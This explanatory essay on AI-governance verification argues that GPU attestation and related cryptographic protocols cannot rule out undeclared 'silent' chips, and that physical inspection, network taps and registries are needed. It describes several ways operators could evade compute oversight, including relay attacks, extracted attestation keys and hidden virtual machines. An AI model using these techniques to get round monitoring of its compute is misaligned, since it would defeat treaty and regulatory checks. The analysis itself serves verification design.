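# Why cryptographic attestation cannot rule out undeclared AI chips, and what physical evidence must add

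## What attestation reports, and what a claim of absence would require

In remote attestation, a computer chip sends a signed report of its identity and software to someone who does not control the machine. Cloud customers use it to check that a rented server runs the code they chose before they hand over confidential data. People who work on AI governance are interested in it because training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). To enforce limits on AI development, a regulator or treaty body would need to know how many of these chips a company or state holds and what they are being used for. Attestation provides fairly good information on both, but only for chips that take part in it.

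Suppose a data centre operator presents valid attestations from 1,024 GPUs, in 128 servers of eight, and says these are all the GPUs it has. The attestations are direct evidence that those 1,024 GPUs exist and run the software they report, but the claim that there are no others is about GPUs that have sent no report.

The *prover* is the operator, who owns the hardware and makes the claim. The *verifier* is whoever checks the claim. The 1,024 GPUs are *declared chips*, meaning that the prover has reported them and they respond to the verifier. A *silent chip* sends the verifier nothing and does not change what other chips send.

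### How one chip attests

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that the manufacturer fuses a unique secret key into each chip at the factory. A chip can use a secret key to produce digital signatures that anyone with the matching public key can check and nobody without the secret key can forge. The fused key certifies a second key, the attestation key, which signs the reports. A chain of certificates links the attestation key to the manufacturer's root certificate. Without this chain, the verifier would learn only that some key had signed the report.

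To request a report, the verifier sends the chip a nonce, a random number it has not used before (32 bytes long for NVIDIA GPUs). The chip must include the nonce in what it signs. Otherwise the operator could record a good report, change the software, and keep replaying the old report.

The body of the report is a measurement, which is a record of what the chip has loaded. It consists of hashes, short fingerprints that come out completely different if the underlying data changes by a single bit. In a typical measured start-up, the hardware hashes each stage of software and folds the result into a register:

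R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(stage))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value of R depends on every stage and on their order, so software cannot erase the record of what loaded before it. The chip signs the measurement together with the nonce and details of its hardware and firmware, and sends the result.

NVIDIA runs the services that check attestation evidence from its own GPUs, and its *Architecture Overview* describes three of them. One stores the "golden" measurements, the values that authentic hardware and software should produce. A second, the Remote Attestation Service, receives the chip's evidence, fetches the matching golden values and returns a signed verdict. A third tracks certificates that NVIDIA has withdrawn. NVIDIA describes the outcome as cryptographic proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware.

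This depends on the keys staying secure. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or who can certify a new key, could in principle produce valid reports without having the chip. Gloria Z also considers it fairly easy to extract keys by physical attack in a treaty setting, where the inspected party has the chips in its own building. Even the claim that 1,024 genuine GPUs exist therefore depends on the manufacturer keeping its keys secure and on the chips resisting tampering.

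### Servers, racks and fleets

Intel's Trust Authority, a service that checks attestation evidence, can cover up to eight NVIDIA GPUs in one request (Intel, 2026). Software on the server collects evidence from each supported GPU in that machine and sends it to Intel. Intel forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service and returns a single signed token. The token contains one true-or-false value for the whole request and a separate entry for each GPU. In Intel's sample, each entry gives the chip's model and a 48-digit identifier, and records that the nonce matched, the signature verified, secure boot was on, debugging was off, and the driver and firmware agreed with their reference values.

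Intel recommends a composite report, which covers both the GPU and the server's main processor. A GPU alone is not a complete trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The GPU relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor to set up the encrypted channel between them and manage what passes through it.

The operator with 1,024 GPUs would need at least 128 such requests. The verifier would then count 1,024 distinct identifiers, each under a valid certificate and a fresh nonce. The true-or-false value in each token covers only the GPUs in that request. One version of Intel's client returns an error if the server contains any GPU of an unsupported model. This is the closest thing in the documentation to a check for extra hardware, but it covers only one server and depends on what NVIDIA's management software detects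 there.

NVIDIA has been extending attestation to larger groups of hardware. On eight-GPU servers from its Hopper generation, one mode places the GPUs and the four switches between them inside a single protected virtual machine, and attestation measures both. For a newer product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, the group is a whole rack, which NVIDIA's confidential computing page describes as a unified security domain spanning 72 GPUs, 36 main processors and the interconnects. The 1,024 GPUs would fill fourteen of these racks, with sixteen GPUs left over. Confidential computing support also reached the earlier Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks in October 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

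A security domain that covers the rack does not by itself provide a single report that vouches for the whole rack. Two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), gave a conference talk in June on progress toward such a report. In their abstract, they call it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches "as a unified trusted system". One difficulty they list is binding separate components into a subsystem so that nobody can relay or substitute an answer. For example, seventy-two valid GPU reports show that seventy-two genuine GPUs answered, but one of those GPUs may be in a different rack. For the switch trays in its racks, NVIDIA documents a process that gathers signed measurements from one board component after another, including the switch chip's firmware, the processor's firmware and the bootloader. Rack-scale attestation in 2026 thus seems to be a collection of component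 reports, with the means of binding them together still being developed.

Above the rack level, NVIDIA offers Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for owners of many GPUs. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to report an inventory along with temperatures, faults and power use. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, the agent also runs attestation, daily or on demand. NVIDIA writes that these checks cover every GPU in the fleet, but "fleet" here means the servers on which the operator has installed and enrolled the agent. That definition suits an owner looking for a misconfigured driver, but it is less useful to an outsider who wants to know what the owner has.

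On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA nevertheless announced that it would require "neocloud" companies outside the United States, which rent out AI computing power, to use Fleet Intelligence so that they can confirm the identity and location of their chips for US export-control audits. The service then covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. In the same announcement, NVIDIA committed to continuing its checks at customers' sites after delivery, so it evidently does not expect the software to be sufficient on its own.

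### Collective attestation

Checking a thousand signatures from a GPU fleet is easy. For larger networks of small devices with much weaker hardware, such as sensors or drones, researchers developed *collective attestation*, in which the devices do most of the checking among themselves. N. Asokan, Ferdinand Brasser and colleagues published the scheme that set the pattern, SEDA (Scalable Embedded Device Attestation), in 2015.

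Before deployment, the owner of the network gives every device one certificate for its key and another that records the hash of its correct software. When two devices become neighbours, they exchange these certificates and agree on a shared secret key. To start a round, the verifier sends a random challenge to any one device. That device passes the request to its neighbours, they pass it to theirs, and each device treats the first neighbour to contact it as its parent. These links form a tree with the first device at the root.

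A device at the end of a branch responds by measuring its own software and sending the result to its parent, which compares it with the hash on the certificate. The parent counts the devices below it and how many of them passed, then sends both counts upward with its own measurement.

Suppose seven devices form a tree, with a root, two children, and two grandchildren under each child. The grandchildren have no devices below them, so they send up (0, 0). Each child checks its two grandchildren, finds both in order and sends up (2, 2). The root checks the two children, adds the totals and reports (6, 6) to the verifier. The verifier checks only the root directly, but learns something about all seven devices. If one grandchild had been running altered software, the root would have reported (5, 6).

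What the verifier learns depends on whether it already knows the network's size. If it knows that there are seven devices, (6, 6) from a sound root accounts for all of them, and a device that had dropped out would show up as a shortfall. Otherwise, the second total is just the number of devices that joined the tree. SEDA was designed for an owner who checks its own network for malicious software, and an owner ordinarily knows what it deployed.

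*Lightweight Swarm Attestation* (Xavier Carpent, Karim ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2017) describes four levels of detail that schemes of this kind can give the verifier. The least informative is a single bit, which is 1 if every device passed. Next come a count, such as SEDA's, and then a list of the devices that passed. The fullest result adds the topology, meaning which device connects to which. Intel's token for eight GPUs supplies the single bit and the list, and a rack-scale report would also need something like the topology. Even the fullest result describes only devices that took part.

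### Zero-knowledge proofs and mutual attestation

Two further tools come up whenever people discuss how to make attestation do more.

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a protocol in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. An honest prover succeeds if the statement is true, and the verifier can make a cheating prover's chance of success as small as it likes if the statement is false. The *verifier's view* is everything the verifier receives during the protocol, including the timing of messages. The proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced a convincing imitation of that view by itself, knowing only that the statement was true.

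An operator might use such a proof to keep its inventory confidential. It could publish a hash of its list of chip certificates, then prove that the list has exactly 1,024 distinct entries, all certified by NVIDIA, without revealing any of them. This proof is about the list. Proofs about what the chips compute take much more computation. Gloria Z notes that a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model produced a particular output slows the model down by several orders of magnitude.

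*Mutual attestation* means that two devices each attest to the other before either trusts the other. For instance, two servers about to share a confidential model would each send a nonce, check the report that came back and open an encrypted channel only if both reports passed. (In a round of SEDA, only the parent checks the child.) A verifier could also require software that makes every declared chip refuse to exchange data with any device that fails attestation. The declared chips would then form a closed group, at least in their own connections.

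### "At least" and "at most"

Let L be the set of chips the operator declares, and C the set of chips that exist within the scope of the operator's statement. If the keys are sound, 1,024 reports with distinct identifiers show that L contains 1,024 genuine chips. Each report is direct evidence for a claim of the form "at least N".

"These are all" means that C is a subset of L, so every chip in scope is on the list. This gives an *upper bound* of 1,024 chips. A single chip in scope that is missing from the list makes the claim false, even if all 1,024 reports are valid. Similarly, a declaration can contain only true entries without being a *complete declaration*, which leaves nothing out. Whether an exchange of messages could ever establish completeness is a separate question.

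The parties have to agree on which chips count, since an operator with 1,024 of the latest GPUs may also have a storeroom of older ones. They also have to agree on a date, because a count that was right on the day of the inspection can be wrong after the next delivery. Most of the difficulty comes from scope, because "all the GPUs it has" can be read in at least three ways.

The narrowest claim of absence covers *this cluster*, meaning a group of GPUs that work together as one machine over a shared fast network. The claim is that no undeclared GPU is attached to that network. It can still be true if there is an undeclared GPU in the next room with no cable to the cluster.

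A claim of absence can also be read more widely, as covering the whole site. It then applies to a GPU in the next room, plugged in or not. If the operator rents space in a shared building, other tenants' GPUs are on the site too, so the claim has to specify whose chips it covers.

The widest scope is *this operator, anywhere*. It covers chips in a warehouse in another country, and perhaps also chips that belong to a subsidiary or that the operator rents from a cloud company, so "has" needs a legal definition as well as a physical one. If a claim is true at this scope, the narrower claims are also true for the operator's own chips. But even a complete search of one site wouldn't show whether the operator has chips in a warehouse elsewhere.

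A similar distinction appears in the literature on AI treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into four subgoals. Two concern declared uses of computing power. The verifier should confirm that models and their outputs were produced as the party describes, and that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require. The other two concern undeclared uses. The verifier should account for the use of known AI data centres, and establish that there are no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used for violations.

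Claims about a cluster or a site belong with the known data centres, and the claim about an operator anywhere belongs with the hidden ones. The fit is imperfect, partly because accounting for a known data centre also means catching declared chips that do undeclared work. Gloria Z describes how the software that manages a server could start a second protected virtual machine beside the one that attested, with neither machine having access to information about the other. The GPUs in such a server answer every challenge, so they pose a different problem from silent chips, although both leave computing power out of the declaration. Another difference is that the hidden data centres in the paper by Baker and colleagues may belong to any actor, whereas the operator in the example makes a claim only about itself.

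Baker and colleagues' paper also suggests that the bound need not be exact, because it covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. By that standard a few dozen silent GPUs would not matter much, and even the whole declared cluster of 1,024 is near the bottom of the range. Gloria Z's figures imply a stricter bound. They show what 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could do unobserved if each GPU performed 10^15 operations a second. Those 100 GPUs would together perform 10^17 operations a second and reach 10^24 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours tight limits on AI development, sets its "strict threshold" at 10^24 operations. The estimate assumes that the GPUs run at full speed; at a more realistic 40% they would need about 290 days. A verifier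 who adopted that threshold would have to rule out a hundred silent GPUs beyond the 1,024, or thirteen more servers.

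## Why no exchange of messages can reveal a silent chip

A verifier who only exchanges messages with the operator cannot rule out undeclared servers, however good the cryptography. The proof does not depend on what the messages contain, so it covers attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and any future protocol that relies only on messages.

### Two worlds with the same messages

In world A, the operator has N chips, declares all of them and follows the protocol. In world B, the operator has the same N chips plus k silent ones, but declares only the N chips and has them behave exactly as in world A. The silent chips may be off, or they may be training a model in another building.

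Suppose the verifier starts by sending a nonce. It has received nothing yet, so the nonce has the same probability distribution in both worlds. The declared chips' reply depends on the nonce, the contents of their memory and any random numbers they draw. All of these have the same distribution in both worlds, so the reply and its arrival time do too. The verifier's next message depends only on what it has received and its own random choices, so the same reasoning applies to every later round. When the protocol ends, the verifier's view has the same distribution in world B as in world A.

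The verifier decides on the basis of its view, so it accepts equally often in both worlds:

Pr[accept | B] = Pr[accept | A]

A usable protocol rarely rejects honest operators. If the verifier accepts the honest operator in world A with probability at least 1 − d, it accepts the cheating operator in world B with the same probability. Its chance of detecting cheating therefore equals its false-alarm rate, which is at most d.

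As an example, take 1,000 operators who each declare 1,024 GPUs. Suppose that 200 of them also have 256 silent GPUs, and that the false-alarm rate is 1%. On average, the verifier passes 792 of the 800 honest operators and 198 of the 200 cheats. Cheats make up 20% of the operators who pass, which was their share before the test, and they also make up 20% of the ten who fail. Bayes' rule gives the same result for a single operator:

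odds of cheating after a pass = (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.99 / 0.99) = 0.25

The test leaves the odds unchanged at 1 to 4. Making the protocol stricter doesn't help. If the verifier runs 100 independent tests and rejects anyone who fails even one, it rejects about 63% of both cheats and honest operators. A protocol that never rejects an honest operator also never catches a cheat.

All this assumes a careful operator. An operator who leaves the extra GPUs on the network, or whose software lists them by mistake, may well reveal them, but those GPUs are then no longer silent.

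### The premises

The proof has three premises: all the verifier's evidence arrives as messages from the prover's side, the extra chips alter none of those messages, and the verifier makes no observations of its own.

Any of these assumptions can fail in practice. If an employee reports a hidden server room, or a manufacturer hands over its sales records, the verifier has evidence from someone outside the prover's control. Silent chips that share a power supply with the declared chips might slow the declared chips enough to change the timing of their replies, although a careful operator could give the silent chips their own supply. A verifier with a camera in the building or a meter on the power line makes its own observations.

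Evidence from outside the protocol can also change a verifier's prior odds that undeclared chips exist, which are not negligible for the industry as a whole. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The paper concludes that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A verifier who is worried by these figures before a successful attestation should be just as worried after it.

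More rounds do not help the verifier, because the proof goes through one round at a time and holds for any number of them. Randomness does not help either. Unpredictable questions catch a prover who would have to prepare false answers in advance, but the declared chips in world B give true answers. Even a verifier with unlimited computing power could not tell the two worlds apart, because the two distributions are identical. The result therefore does not depend on some party being unable to solve a hard mathematical problem in time, as many cryptographic guarantees do.

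If silent chips do leave a trace, the upper limit on the verifier's chance of detecting them rises. Total variation distance is the usual measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the verifier's views in the two worlds are a distance ε apart, its chance of detecting the cheat is at most d + ε. With d = 1% and ε = 5%, that is at most 6% in one test.

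Repetition helps once ε is above zero. Suppose silent chips trip a sensor on 5% of readings and nothing else trips it. A hundred independent readings would detect them 99.4% of the time. A fairly weak sensor can therefore be more useful to the verifier than any amount of additional cryptography, if it responds to silent chips at all and the operator can't interfere with it.

### Tests of capacity

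A test of computing capacity cannot rule out undeclared chips either. If a verifier gives the operator a test that N chips can pass, an operator with N + k chips can pass it too, by running it on N of them and leaving the rest idle.

1,024 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, complete about 3.7 × 10^21 operations in an hour. Suppose the verifier sets a task of that size and gets a correct answer after exactly an hour. An operator with 1,280 GPUs could have finished in 48 minutes and waited 12 minutes before replying. It could also have run the task on 1,024 GPUs while the other 256 trained something else. The response time is therefore good evidence that the operator has at least 1,024 GPUs' worth of computing power, but no evidence that it has no more than that.

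Even if the extra chips work on the test and change the answers, the verifier gets no upper bound on the number of chips. That would require a test that an operator with more chips would fail, but an operator that adds hardware can still do everything it could do before, unless it runs into a physical limit. For example, 1,280 GPUs may not fit in a room built for 1,024, or may need more power than the room can supply.

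Outside help also weakens the lower bound. In *Isolated Proofs of Knowledge and Isolated Zero Knowledge*, Damgård, Nielsen and Wichs note that a prover may forward messages between the verifier and an outside party that does all the work, so a test of a specific machine needs some limit on that machine's communication with others. Tests that fill a chip's memory can show that declared chips have no room for other work during the test, but they don't cover silent chips either.

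### Proofs about lists

Zero-knowledge proofs cannot reveal a silent chip, although they can establish negative statements. For example, an operator who has published a hash of its chip list can prove that a given serial number is not on the list without revealing anything else about the list. Cryptographers call this a proof of non-membership.

A silent chip really is absent from the list, so the operator could produce a valid proof of non-membership for each of its 256 silent GPUs. The verifier wants to know whether any GPU within the scope of the claim is missing from the list. A proof that the list has exactly 1,024 entries doesn't show this, since the list has 1,024 entries whether or not the silent GPUs exist.

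*Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2014) explains that an ordinary zero-knowledge proof shows that some secret w stands in a given mathematical relation to a digital input x. In the chip example, x is the published hash and w is the list behind it. The limitation arises because this relation does not refer to any warehouse.

Fisch and colleagues also define a physical version, in which the prover shows that an object has some physical property and someone must measure the object. In one of their examples, Alice wants to show Bob that two bins hold the same number of balls without revealing the number. She prepares two more pairs of bins. For each pair, she picks a random number and puts that many balls in both bins. Bob picks one pair and checks that its bins match. Alice then empties her original bins into the other pair, one into each bin, and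 Bob checks that the totals are equal. If she cheats, he has at least an even chance of catching her. The random balls hide nearly everything about the original number, but Bob still has to look into the bins and count.

In a protocol intended for nuclear disarmament, an inspector fires neutrons at a warhead and a template to learn whether they match without learning the design. The inspector tests only the warheads that the state brings forward for dismantling. The state could pass every test honestly while keeping other warheads in a bunker, much as an operator could pass attestation while keeping silent GPUs.

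The security of these protocols also depends on a list of the physical operations the parties can perform. Ideally, any action outside the list would either be recognisable as cheating or have no effect on the protocol. Fisch and colleagues call this "not a formal mathematical notion, but a physical assumption". The claim that an operator has no other chips needs the same kind of assumption, for instance that nobody can bring a server into the building unobserved.

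Cryptocurrency exchanges have a similar problem with *proofs of reserves*. An exchange can show that it controls certain coins by signing a message with their keys, but customers want to know whether it can pay everyone it owes. Showing that requires a lower bound on its assets and an upper bound on its debts, and the signatures supply only the lower bound. After the exchange FTX collapsed, crypto companies promoted reserve reports as evidence of their viability, but Bloomberg Tax pointed out in *Audit Watchdog Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ on Crypto Reserve Reports* (2023) that the reports do not cover liabilities. According to Blockworks' *Crypto ‘Proof of Reserves’ Don’t Prove Solvency*, the firms that prepare them often rely on information from the exchange itself. Staff at the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, warned investors in *Exercise Caution With Third-Party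 Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023) that such reports are "inherently limited" as evidence that an exchange's assets cover what it owes its customers.

An exchange can partly close this gap by publishing a commitment to all its customers' balances and letting each customer check that theirs is included. A customer whose balance is missing has strong reason to complain, but a loan can stay hidden if the lender keeps quiet. If a GPU is omitted, perhaps the only outsider who could notice is the company that made or sold it, which is one reason for interest in registries.

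Proofs about lists are still useful alongside physical searches. If an inspector finds a GPU in a storeroom, the operator cannot add it undetected to a list whose hash it published the month before. A proof of non-membership would then show that the GPU was undeclared.

### Mutual attestation and neighbour lists

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fairly complete design, called FlexHEG, for the closed group of chips that mutual attestation could create. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a second chip placed between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure. In the main variant, the guarantee processor handles all data going in and out, so it can encrypt that data and keep records of it.

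A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* by Petrie and Aarne (2025), sets out how such devices would form a cluster:

1. The operator declares a network graph, which gives an identifier for every device and states which devices may send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor works out from the graph which devices it needs to send to.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from an outside governance body that has to approve the connections or from a table stored on the device.
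4. It generates a random session key, encrypts it for each approved recipient and sends it to them.
5. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the data that follows.

Because no other device can read the traffic, the scheme could confine a training run to 1,024 particular GPUs, as long as nobody breaches the enclosures and the keys do not leak. Petrie and Aarne list this among its applications.

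The 256 silent GPUs have no session keys and cannot join the run, but they can train a different model among themselves. If they are ordinary GPUs without guarantee processors, the protocol does not affect them. If they are FlexHEG devices that take public keys from a stored table, they can form their own encrypted cluster without anyone outside knowing. Only the version with outside approval would force them to make contact, and only if every device had to use it.

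A more promising idea is to build chips that eventually stop working if they stay silent. Petrie and colleagues discuss guarantee processors that block the chip unless it installs a signed update every three months or so, and operating licences that expire. They add that states might one day be able to show each other that nobody has issued a licence for a given device. The device could not then be operating, even if no one had inspected it.

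A scheme of this sort does not contradict the two-world proof, because silent chips could still exist in world B, although they would be useless. But it depends on every relevant chip having the lock and on nobody breaking it, and no exchange of messages can establish either condition. Older chips are a particular difficulty. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that rogue actors might stockpile chips without the mechanism, and leave it to intelligence agencies to find them.

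Another proposed workaround is to have the declared chips report what they are connected to. NVIDIA's software already does this for its eight-GPU Hopper servers. According to NVIDIA's *PPCIE architecture* page, the software counts the GPUs and the switches between them, then compares their connections with the expected layout once they have attested. This kind of check may well detect a ninth GPU wired into the switches.

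If every device on a network listed its neighbours truthfully, the verifier could start from one declared GPU and map everything reachable from it (a "connected component" in mathematics). A second group of GPUs with no cable to the first would be missing from the map, with no sign that it existed. The operator could still move data between the groups on a disk. It could also unplug extra GPUs before the check and reconnect them afterwards, so even the map of the first group is accurate only for the time at which the devices reported. Neighbour lists can support a claim about one cluster, but they provide little evidence about the whole site and none about the operator's chips elsewhere.

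### Configuration checks and compute accounting

FlexHEG's designers propose two checks on how devices are connected. Both rely on physical facts or outside records for what messages cannot cover.

As one check, an operator could show that its devices form only small clusters with little bandwidth to the outside, and in return the verifier might exempt it from reporting its workloads in detail. The bandwidth limit is meant to keep a small cluster from working as part of a larger one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that several sites with, say, 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run.

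This check does put an upper bound on how many chips can work closely with the declared ones, but only because the enclosure leaves data no way around the guarantee processor. If the operator could drill a hole in the enclosure and attach another cable, the devices might still report a small cluster in valid messages. The bound also does not cover chips that work separately.

The other check is for missing chips. A data centre operator might want to prove that it has not diverted any of the devices it bought for a site by showing that they are all now on the same network. If it bought 1,024 and 1,024 respond, none are missing. This reasoning is sound, but the expected total has to come from a source other than the devices, as with SEDA.

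Petrie and colleagues apply similar reasoning to chips' past work in a scheme they call *compute accounting*. Guarantee processors issue signed receipts for every workload and for idle time. The operator shows that no receipt belongs to a forbidden training run and that the receipts add up to the full capacity of its data centres. Over 30 days, 1,024 GPUs, each running at 10^15 operations a second, could perform about 2.65 × 10^24 operations. If the receipts account for that amount, the declared GPUs could not have done any other work.

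The accounts also balance in world B, because the capacity of the silent GPUs appears on neither side. Running at full speed, 256 of them would reach the 10^24 operations of the "strict threshold" in about 45 days, or in 113 days at 40% utilisation. Compute accounting therefore needs a figure for total capacity that does not come from the operator. Petrie and colleagues recognise this, and would also monitor chip factories and register powerful AI chips to stop anyone from evading the scheme with a secret data centre.

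Silent chips can even undermine claims about a declared model. Receipts may show that a model took fewer than 10^24 operations to train, but the operator could have used undeclared GPUs to produce some of its training data. Petrie and colleagues call this an open problem, but think it is likely solvable. A claim that the model took at most 10^24 operations is therefore partly a claim that no undeclared chips contributed to it.

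### A zero-knowledge proof of training

A more recent proposal has a similar structure. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) describe how a developer could prove that it trained a model as declared without revealing the model's design. Earlier estimates put the overhead of such proofs at hundreds of thousands of times the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect an overhead of only 2–10%, mainly because the auditor would check random samples.

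The scheme relies on Merkle roots. A Merkle root is a single hash computed from a large collection of values. The developer can later reveal any of those values and prove that it was in the collection. Before training starts, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the training procedure, the dataset and the model's initial weights. At each training step, it publishes Merkle roots for six intermediate results in every layer of the model.

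Once the developer can no longer change these records, the auditor picks steps and values at random. The developer reruns those steps and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the values follow from the declared procedure. If 1% of the values in a result are wrong, a random sample of 4,605 values has about a 10^−20 chance of missing them all. But the auditor cannot check every step. If it samples 1,000 steps, it has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of missing a developer who cheated on 1% of them. If the developer cheated on a single step in a run of 100,000, the same sample has only a 1% chance of including it.

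Much of this still has to be built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list thirteen open problems. When they wrote, nobody had produced a zero-knowledge proof, in the arithmetic GPUs use, for the backward pass of a full language model, the stage that calculates how to adjust the weights.

Even if all of it worked, every record would come from the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a developer could fabricate consistent records of computations that never happened. They therefore add an independent check, a network tap on the cables between servers. They prefer a tap that the auditor owns and installs, and they describe the basis for trusting it as physical. Another version uses network cards that attest to their own software. It would be easier to deploy on existing clusters, but they consider it weaker against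 an attacker who tampers with the firmware or the supply chain. In the long run, they want physical taps everywhere.

The tap matters most for detecting hidden work. A developer that wanted to stay under a legal threshold could secretly use a larger model, more data or more training steps than it declared. Using a larger model or more data leaves values that do not match the published records. For example, if the developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, seven random checks would reveal this with 99% probability. But if it runs extra steps and publishes nothing about them, the records it does publish contain no errors.

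The tap reveals the extra steps because the servers have to exchange data at every step. If the developer declares 100,000 steps and the tap records the traffic of 120,000, the auditor can find the discrepancy by comparing the two numbers, without a cryptographic proof.

The tap records only what passes through the cable it is on. It misses traffic among the eight GPUs inside a server, and it would miss everything in a separate cluster of 32 servers that the auditor didn't know about. The design assumes that the auditor has an observation point on every link between servers, and extending it to training across several sites is one of the open problems. The claim in the formal appendix is that the developer carried out the declared run as declared, which can still be true if the operator trains a second model on silent GPUs.

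### Is the result trivial?

This result is useful mainly because it helps readers distinguish claims that can look alike in a policy document. The mathematics is simple, and the conclusion can fairly be called obvious, since nobody would expect to learn about a chip that never communicates.

| Claim | Can messages from the operator establish it? |
| --- | --- |
| The operator has at least 1,024 genuine GPUs | Yes, if the chips' keys are secure |
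| The declared GPUs are running approved software | Yes, on the same condition |
| The operator's published list has exactly 1,024 entries | Yes |
| Only the declared GPUs could read the traffic of a training run | Yes, if the enclosures hold and the keys do not leak |
| No undeclared GPU is attached to the cluster | Only as far as the declared devices can detect it |
| A declared model took at most 10^24 operations | Only for the work done on declared GPUs |
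| The operator has at most 1,024 GPUs | No |
| The operator has trained no model above 10^24 operations | No |

The bottom row is probably the most important for an AI treaty. A promise not to train certain models covers everything the operator does, on any hardware, so it includes a claim that the operator has no large stock of silent chips. This is easy to miss because the promise is about conduct, which good records seem able to support.

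Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found more attention to keeping monitored chips within the rules than to finding hidden ones. For two of the eight, their tables show no measure for detecting hidden capacity. Better monitoring of declared chips cannot make up for this gap in detection, though this doesn't mean that anyone thinks attestation can find hidden chips.

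Attestation is still useful once someone has established by other means which chips exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends roughly this order. The parties would first locate the chips, through declarations backed by physical inspection or by monitoring the factories, and then track them with security cameras or secure mechanisms on the chips.

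## What theorems on relayed answers, location and isolation say about physical assumptions

An inspector who counts 1,024 GPUs in a data centre and receives 1,024 valid attestations over the network may still be wrong about how many GPUs the operator has. Suppose the operator keeps its 1,024 declared GPUs in another building and fills the inspected hall with 1,024 undeclared ones. Software in the hall forwards every challenge to the declared GPUs and passes back their replies. The inspector's count matches the declared total, but the operator has 2,048 GPUs.

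To combine a physical count with attestation, a verifier has to know that the answers come from the machines it counted. In a *relay attack*, one device passes off another's answers as its own. Cryptographers have studied this problem since the 1980s and have proved exactly how much some physical assumptions achieve.

### A remote chip that passes for a local one

Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, considered the problem from a computer user's side. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that attests to the software the computer has loaded. Alice wants to know whether her PC is free of malicious software, so she plugs in a small device she trusts and requests an attestation. Malware on the PC forwards the request to a TPM in the attacker's own computer, which is running approved software. Alice's device receives a valid certificate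 and signature, so she trusts the PC and types her passwords into it, even though it is infected. Parno called this a cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

To find the mistake in Alice's reasoning, Parno wrote it out in predicate logic. In words, the axioms are:

1. If a trusted person vouches that a computer is physically secure, it is.
2. A TPM on a computer that is not physically secure cannot be trusted.
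3. A TPM on a physically secure computer can be trusted.
4. A computer with a trusted TPM can be trusted.
5. A computer with an untrusted TPM cannot be trusted.
6. If a computer reports that a certain TPM is installed on it, the TPM is on that computer.

Alice vouches for her PC, but malware makes the PC report that it contains the attacker's TPM. Axiom 6 accepts that report, so the TPM counts as being on the PC, and the PC is trusted by axioms 1, 3 and 4. But the same TPM is on the attacker's computer, which is not physically secure, so the PC is untrusted by axioms 2 and 5. Parno traces the contradiction to axiom 6. The certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine TPM, but the only evidence that this TPM is in Alice's PC is the PC's own report.

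Parno shows that cutting the PC off from the network is not enough to stop the attack. The attacker owns the remote TPM and can physically extract its private key, since TPMs were designed to resist only software attacks. The attacker then gives the malware the key, the certificate and a list of approved measurements, which let it imitate the TPM without a network connection.

Modern server chips have a similar weakness. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, note that attestation of protected virtual machines certifies what code is running but gives no evidence of where it is running. They also cite physical attacks, some costing less than $1,000, that have extracted attestation keys from Intel's hardware.

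Parno replaces axiom 6 with a stronger assumption. Either a hardwired channel connects the user's device to the local TPM, or a trusted person states which TPM is in which computer, for instance through a code the manufacturer prints on the case. An ordinary cable does not count as a hardwired channel because, as De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020) explain in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, malware can sit between the socket and the security chip and forward what arrives. A chip could refuse challenges that do not come through a socket it has checked, but then an accomplice can plug a second challenger into the same kind of socket on the remote device and repeat the verifier's messages there. De Oliveira Nunes and his colleagues conclude that another machine can replay any challenge a machine can deliver, and propose using a human fingerprint as the challenge because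 a finger is hard to clone in real time.

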